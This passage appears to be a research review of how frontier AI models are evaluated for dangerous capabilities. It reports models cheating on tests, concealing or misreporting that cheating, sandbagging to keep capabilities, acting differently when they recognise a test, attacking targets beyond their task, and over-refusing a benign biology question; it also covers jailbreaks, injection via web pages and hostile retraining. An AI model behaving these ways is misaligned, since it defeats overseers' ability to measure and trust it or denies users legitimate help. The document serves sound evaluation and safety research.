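"Independent" here means that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the next, which is often false in practice. A model's average may combine tasks it always solves with tasks it always fails, as GPT-5's largely did on METR's tasks, and more attempts then add little. On a live network, defenders might notice the first failed attack and block the rest. Dependence can also help attackers, who may learn from a failure and write a better prompt. A bound from failed attempts holds only for the set-up that testers used, so testers can't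 infer from 300 failures with a limit of 1 million tokens what the model would do with 50 million.

To measure how much separate attempts help, McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. Short attempts seem to work well for questions, but a long task needs enough tokens in one attempt to finish it. Testers can't assume that many short attempts will make up for a low token limit.

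Testers can report results for each task separately to avoid treating an average as the chance of success on every task. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is and how much different factors contribute to the variation in scores.

### No further training

Attackers who have a model's parameters can also train it further. *The Elicitation Game*, a study from February 2025, tested ways of finding hidden abilities in models that had been trained to show them only when given a password, so the researchers knew what there was to find. Of the methods they tried without the password, further training worked best. It might not work as well on abilities that are weak or incomplete, or on those that a model hides without being deliberately trained to.

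In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model further to search the web for biological information and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions, among other things. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than experts at correcting laboratory instructions.

The researchers also trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on a harder set rose so little that the gain could be due to chance. Without hints, it failed every exercise on a simulated network. Three other methods, including choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Many of the remaining failures came from poor time management or giving up too soon, which training on the puzzles did little to correct. These results are more informative than a single low score because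 they show that several methods failed to raise the score much. But the researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their scaffold was simple.

### From a score to a curve

A score measured at one token limit can't show whether the model had reached its best performance. McFadyen and colleagues recommend instead reporting a curve that gives, for each budget *B*, the share of attempts that succeed within *B* tokens. Testers can get the whole curve from one set of runs by giving each attempt a high limit and recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this method with costs in place of tokens and doesn't tell the agents their budget. If agents knew their budget, they might work differently when it was small, and the early part of a long attempt would then not show how well they would do on a small budget.

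The slope at the end of the curve shows whether a larger budget might have changed the result. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

A test can understate what a model can do if the model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can check for this by measuring the slope of the score curve, which is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens at its current rate of improvement. Some evaluators treat a slope below 1 as weak growth. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, the slope is about 6.6, so the final score is probably still too low. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only mean that the agent's tools are limiting its score.

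Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of three spending limits, and each attempt uses its full allowance:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 |
| $10 | 25 | $40 |
| $40 | 30 | $133 |

The cost per success falls at first because more attempts have time to succeed, then rises because most of the extra money goes to attempts that will fail anyway. The $10 limit is the most economical of the three, but it is not necessarily the right one for a safety test. A criminal choosing among thousands of easy targets might stop at $10, while a government trying to break into one important network would pay $133 for a success.

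A safety test's computing budget should depend on the threat model. The test can support a claim that a model is too weak to help a particular attacker if it allows as much computing as that attacker could afford, or if scores clearly level off before that point. Otherwise, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The required budget may be small. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could pay. Testers spend more in total because they run many tasks many times. They should also allow for falling prices, since an attack that is too expensive at a model's release may be cheap a year later.

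### Doing elicitation well and reporting it

Elicitation used to depend heavily on the habits of whoever ran the test. In July 2025, AISI published a checklist to make it more systematic, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Under the protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study and decide what kind of analysis they will do. They then fix obvious failures, make sure the model can use its tools, and try different prompts and scaffolds. They record which methods helped and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the ones that failed. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

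Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best result, some of the improvement may be luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions, improve their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions, and calculate the final score on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they don't look at until they have finished making changes.

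Readers need to know how a test was run, but often they can't find out. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources that reported results on their five main benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't state how many times the model attempted each task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. The table combines some of its requirements with the limits that McFadyen and colleagues want testers to disclose.

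| What to report | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Whether refusals lowered the score |
| Prompts, tools and any further training | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Limits on tokens, time and attempts | Whether the model ran out of budget |
| Number of runs and statistical uncertainty | Whether the result could be due to chance |
| Results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability | Whether the conclusion follows from the score |

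Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show those details to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers of a complete report have a chance to notice if the test was poor.

### Would ordinary attackers get these results?

One objection to all this effort is that most attackers couldn't match it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, a good training system and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, none of which a lone beginner has. Tests can also exaggerate what a beginner would get if they count an attempt as successful when any of its answers is correct, because the beginner would have to recognise the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, and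 fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

How much repeated attempts help depends on the kind of attack. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, so trying many times is realistic. Someone following laboratory instructions may wait days to learn that a step failed and still not know why. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 without it. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a threat model in which a beginner makes a biological weapon.

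But ordinary attackers don't always have to do the elicitation themselves. Once a skilled person has removed an open-weight model's refusals or built a better scaffold, anyone can download the result, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, but considers highly motivated attackers a concern. A developer can't withdraw a model's parameters when someone finds a better elicitation method, so before publishing them it should give more weight to the highest score its testers can get.

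For a model that stays on the developer's servers, testers can report separate results for different attackers. AISI suggests varying the elicitation to match an attacker's technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing. *CT0* (2026) accepts the best score from several attempts as an upper bound for decisions about risk, but objects to comparing it with scores from single attempts. Reporting both would help a developer choose its protections. If a model reaches a dangerous level only after a million dollars of further training, the priority is to stop anyone from stealing its parameters. If it reaches that level in a $10 run with an ordinary scaffold, the developer also needs safeguards against misuse by its own customers.

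## Models that cheat, hold back or recognise the test

A model's own behaviour can make a test score misleading, even when testers have better tools and larger budgets. A model may look more capable than it is if it cheats by getting the answer in a way the rules forbid. It looks less capable if it deliberately does worse than it could, which testers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can lead it to cheat, sandbag, or behave more or less safely than it would in real use, though awareness doesn't raise or lower a score by itself.

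Every model that AISI checked for cheating in 2026 tried to cheat, and the newest models often recognise when they are being tested. The clearest examples of sandbagging still come from experiments in which researchers trained a model to hold back, told it to or gave it a reason to.

### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task should not permit, by doing something out of scope or against the rules. Applying this definition to a hacking test takes care, because the task itself is to break into computers. An agent may break into the target machine to find the flag, but it is cheating if it attacks the machine running the test or searches the internet for the solution.

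All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat, although no prompt told them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. To find these attempts, AISI used another AI model to read the transcript of each run, a log of the tested model's reasoning, its commands and their results. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found.

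| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between the three OpenAI models could be. AISI treats all the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

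More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trained the model, including the training meant to make it behave as intended. METR says the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task can also affect it. A rate measured on one set of hacking tasks therefore may not apply to other work.

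Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

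These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raises scores. AISI staff review transcripts before publishing a capability result, and as far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has published.

Some cheating succeeds. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. This awareness raised the model's measured ability, but only slightly on average. After reviewing the runs more closely, Anthropic lowered two of the model's scores by 0.24 percentage points each, one of them from 86.81% to 86.57%.

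### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating was a much bigger problem in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, in three ways.

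| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the model had worked honestly in the runs where it cheated, it would have succeeded in some and failed in others. Counting all of these runs as failures therefore probably makes the estimate too low, and counting them all as successes probably makes it too high. Leaving them out seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

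The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks have a large influence on the result. Rearranging the formula for the success curve gives

*H* = *t* × (odds of success)^(1/*b*)

Suppose that only 40-hour tasks determine the horizon, and that the model solves 30% of them honestly, cheats on 40% and fails the other 30%. The odds of success are 3 to 7 if cheating counts as failure and 7 to 3 if it counts as success. If *b* is 1, the horizon is 17 hours in the first case and 93 hours in the second. If success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so that *b* is 0.5, the horizons are 7 and 218 hours.

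METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend, because the time horizon had become too uncertain to settle the question.

Cheating in a test for dangerous capabilities may be informative. A model that breaks into the software scoring it has shown some skill at hacking, even if it never attempted the intended task. Recording the run only as a failure would hide that skill.

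### How testers detect evaluation awareness

The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, cites DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes this finding to the lab Neo Research, whose tests also included Kimi K2.6.

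Testers can also ask a model directly whether a situation is a test. This measures its ability to recognise tests, while its unprompted remarks show how readily it considers that it may be in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both in four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

Clues that a model is being tested may be in the computer environment or in the task itself. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

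Clues in the test environment are easier to remove than clues in the task itself. In November 2025, AISI reported that models could no longer reliably tell real tasks from the same kind of task run in its improved scaffold. When asked, however, they could still distinguish ordinary use from tests of alignment, which check whether a model reliably pursues intended goals. An alignment test has to give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, and an unusually convenient opportunity may reveal that it is a test.

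A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It sampled 50 points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses to a contrived blackmail scenario, and counted a response as showing awareness if any of the translations suggested that the model was thinking about a test. By this measure, the model was very often aware of the test, including in many responses that didn't mention it. The method may overcount, since one ambiguous translation out of 50 is enough, but the result suggests that counting written remarks can miss many cases.

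Anthropic has also used internal evidence with its newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports how often Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice by the model. They did so in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the 43% to correct Anthropic's other results.

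### What awareness does to safety tests

In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, two days apart. Apollo found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's responses often included remarks that it was being tested. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo therefore did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". Apollo concluded that good behaviour in these tests was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

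The problem persisted in the autumn, when Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

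A simple calculation shows why unvoiced awareness matters so much here. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of test runs, recognises the test in a share *a* of them, and always behaves well when it does. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise the test is then

*m* / (1 − *a*)

If *m* is 0.2% and *a* is 40%, the rate is 0.33%, still very low. If the model recognises the test in 98% of runs but mentions it in only 40%, the rate is 10%. Testers who can count only written remarks can't tell these cases apart.

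OpenAI tried to make models less aware of being tested by using more realistic tasks. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, with simulated tool responses, and compared what Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did next. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Awareness shown in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's better behaviour in this comparison, though awareness that did not appear there still might.

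Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, and a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 supports this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a forbidden shortcut it could take, and added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

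OpenAI's researchers found the opposite pattern in a larger comparison. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For instance, an agent that thinks it is in a programming exercise may ignore a warning because it assumes only the finished code counts.

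Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose improved their behaviour substantially, and telling them a false purpose made it worse. This may also explain peralice's result, because the model learned from the added line that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, it is more useful to know what a model thinks a test is measuring than how often it recognises that it is being tested.

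A model can also act carelessly because it believes its environment is simulated. In simulations by AISI, Astra attacked external targets beyond the scope of its task, and in its reasoning it often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. AISI had not yet established how far this belief influenced Astra.

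### Why ability tests suffer less

Evaluation awareness is a smaller threat to tests of ability than to tests of propensity. If a model completes a network attack without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was in a test. Testers can also train a model on similar tasks to draw the ability out, but in a propensity test, that training would change the tendency they are trying to measure.

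Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity in Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions stayed about the same, so there was no sign that it had been holding back because it recognised the test. But the intervention modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage of the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

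Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test might be one way it spots misuse, in which case it would do this with real users too. The biology result is also less conclusive than it looks, because suppressing the patterns reduced the model's unvoiced awareness without eliminating it.

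An inability argument relies on the model failing ability tests. But a model that recognised the test and failed on purpose could produce exactly the same scores as one that lacked the ability. Test awareness therefore matters a great deal when a developer says its model is below a capability threshold, but little once a model has crossed it.

### Sandbagging

A model might deliberately underperform on a test, or "sandbag", if a good score would have consequences that conflict with its goals. Apollo Research tested this in 2025 by constructing situations in which a model stood to lose capabilities. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its capabilities so that it could pursue a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was, so the result shows that a model can sandbag when it has a reason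 to, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary test. More recently, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to.

AISI and colleagues from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested ways of detecting sandbagging in an experiment called an auditing game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password, to prove that it had an ability it did not use without the password.

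A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed a sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three decoys as sandbagging. In the second phase it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average. The blue team clearly could not rely on its methods, though five models are too few to prove that the methods were useless.

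AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* covers ten methods, including some that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Type of method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Studying the model's outputs | Very little success |
| Examining its internal activity | More promising, but with false alarms that made the results hard to trust |
| Training it further on the test itself | Restored full performance every time, but also improved some decoys |

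Training on the test needed only one correct worked example. It worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since an honest model may also improve after seeing an example. Removal may be enough for a developer that only wants to know how capable a model is. AISI thinks detection still matters, because a model that sandbags might be deceiving people in other ways.

This remedy requires testers to write a correct example, which may be impossible for a messy, open-ended task, and outside testers often don't have permission to train the model. The red team had also trained the underperformance into the models directly, which may have made it easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed by itself. But a model that developed sandbagging by itself might be easier to catch if it had to reason about when to do it. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models,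 including five from a practice game, so they could not estimate how often any method works.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers review transcripts to find out why a model got its score, which may be too low because the model refused tasks or its tools broke, or too high because it cheated.

AISI tried this systematically on 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. The models dated from February 2024 to May 2025. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten of the puzzles and noted anything odd. They then used software to measure features such as transcript length and the number of commands, and searched for particular phrases. They also had a language model label messages in a smaller set of runs.

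One model refused to work on the puzzles in about 30% of its runs. It repeatedly submitted an apology in place of a flag, which the scoring software recorded as an ordinary wrong answer. If such a model solved 35% of all its runs, it would have solved 35 out of every 70 it attempted, or 50%, and AISI would have understated its ability by 15 points. Other models gave up less openly. They stopped using their tools, wrote long summaries and asked the user for help.

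People can't read every transcript. Many of AISI's had more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Automated review is much faster but makes its own mistakes. The language model AISI used for review received one message at a time, without the commands or the reasoning, so it could miss behaviour that was visible only across several steps. AISI has since released tools to help with review, including Inspect Scout and, in October 2026, Transect, which helps testers choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

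Transcript review also can't show how a model would have scored without the refusals or cheating it reveals. To find out, testers have to fix the cause and run the test again, which they may not have time to do before a release. A transcript contains only what the model wrote and did, so if the model gave no reasoning, a deliberate failure can look the same as a genuine one.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might only have become better at avoiding detection. It thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether the models' behaviour had improved, because an ordinary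 test before release couldn't show this.

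## Tests of the safeguards placed around a model

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't reflect how it performs in public use, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A developer deciding whether to release such a model needs to know both what it can do without safeguards and how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards and use that ability.

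Developers usually combine several kinds of safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers filtering training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and limiting access.

### Results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results. The table shows how the two results together would affect a release decision.

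| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Release is probably safe, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Restricted access may be safe, but the parameters need protection from theft |
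| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | The developer should fix the safeguards before any release |

They tried this on four models from 2024. To estimate what the models knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Score on the chemistry questions | Unsafe requests it complied with |
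|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Assessing a model's risk requires both its chemistry score and its compliance rate. o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often. o1 complied about as often as Gemini, but it knew much more and would be more useful to someone who stole it. With only 39 requests, small differences in compliance mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance. The requests were plain, so the results don't show how well the refusals would hold up against someone trying to get past them. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test that too.

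Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even if the model can't do anything dangerous, because it shows whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a more capable successor. This is their reply to the objection that a safety case needs only one good argument. It seems right, since several developers have already found that they can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Bowen and colleagues also accept the objection that a version without safeguards is a security risk, but think companies can manage the risk by restricting access.

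A single refusal rate may also not show which safeguard is working. OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and also uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. The model refused every request with all its safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the classifiers off, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance. Earlier models had refused every request without classifiers. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without classifiers.

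### How testers measure the effort

A safeguard test needs a specific claim to check. For example, a developer might claim that a person without special training can't get reliable help with a biological weapon in 20 hours of trying. The claim determines who should play the attacker, how long they should have and what access they need. Access matters because a customer who can train the model further may be able to weaken its refusals, while someone with an ordinary account can only send it messages.

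Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, since a model may agree to help and then give a useless answer. UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many harmful requests. It considers a jailbreak strong if the resulting answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This measure requires knowing what a model can do without safeguards.

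By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

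When testers get past the safeguards, the effort they spent is only an upper limit on the effort needed, because another attacker might be faster. If they fail after 50 hours, they learn that their own team would need more than 50 hours, but another team might still succeed in less time.

Results for biology may not apply to other subjects. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of request, and that some recent systems could be broken with basic attacks. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In one comparison, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

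Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For such attacks, the number of queries and the computing cost may matter more than the hours a person spends.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

A small expert team can't try everything that thousands of attackers might. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet public, in 44 simulated settings. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked, and AISI's experts were available for appeals.

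Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The success rate depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit counted | Share in which attackers succeeded |
|---|---|
| Individual attempts | 3.4% |
| User sessions | 12.7% |
| Types of rule-breaking tested on each model | 100% |

Although over 96% of attempts were unsuccessful, every model failed in every way tested. The second result is more relevant when an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat, so testing only the chat would have missed the agents' greater weakness.

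The organisers then tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Because the organisers had chosen attacks that worked well in the competition, the results show how easily people can reuse attacks but not how quickly a newcomer would discover one. Many of the rules concerned ordinary business matters, such as keeping customers' data private, so the results are weak evidence about the stronger protections that some companies use against biological misuse.

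### The effect on legitimate users

A model that refused everything would pass any test of its safeguards, so testers also need to check whether it still answers harmless questions. Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose 10 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For every million requests, it would block about 10 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

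SecureBio's BioTIER test uses 542 expert-written prompts to measure how often models answer dangerous questions and how often they refuse harmless ones. Some prompts cover the most dangerous topics, some cover work that should be open to verified researchers, and the rest are questions that anyone should be able to ask. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, while most models' scores hardly changed. A safeguard test done at release can therefore be out of date even if the model keeps the same name.

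bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example of the cost to researchers. A molecular biologist asked several models about a method of preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and the biologist rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. This was only one question, but it shows how overly strict safeguards could push legitimate users towards models with weaker ones.

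### Open-weight models and hostile retraining

Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testers need to measure what it can do after someone has retrained it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Filtering the training data may last longer than other safeguards, because the model never learns the dangerous material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about weapons and then trained models from scratch. Filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, a filtered one would score 35%.

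*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, far more than models with safeguards added after training. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

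Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, then tested data filtering in protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data of some. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore affected mainly the predictions for viral proteins, and its effect was larger in larger models.

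The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. The table gives the computing cost of restoring the models' ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins, assuming a high-end chip costs $4 an hour.

| Model size | Cost of restoring performance |
|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 |

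Between the two larger models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If this continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. That price might deter a casual user but wouldn't stop a well-funded group. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". It also notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

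The study covered one family of models and trained each version only once. It measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and left out the cost of finding suitable data, which is mostly public for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues think it may be necessary to control access to the models or the data as well. They found some support for controlling data, because training models on some viral families gave them little ability on others. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* is less encouraging, because its tests suggest that filtered models may already contain useful signals about viruses, which simple techniques can bring out.

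Keeping the models private may not be enough either, since coding agents might rebuild them. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI tools from scientific papers, and some of its versions outperformed the published tools.

### Whether a breakable safeguard is worth having

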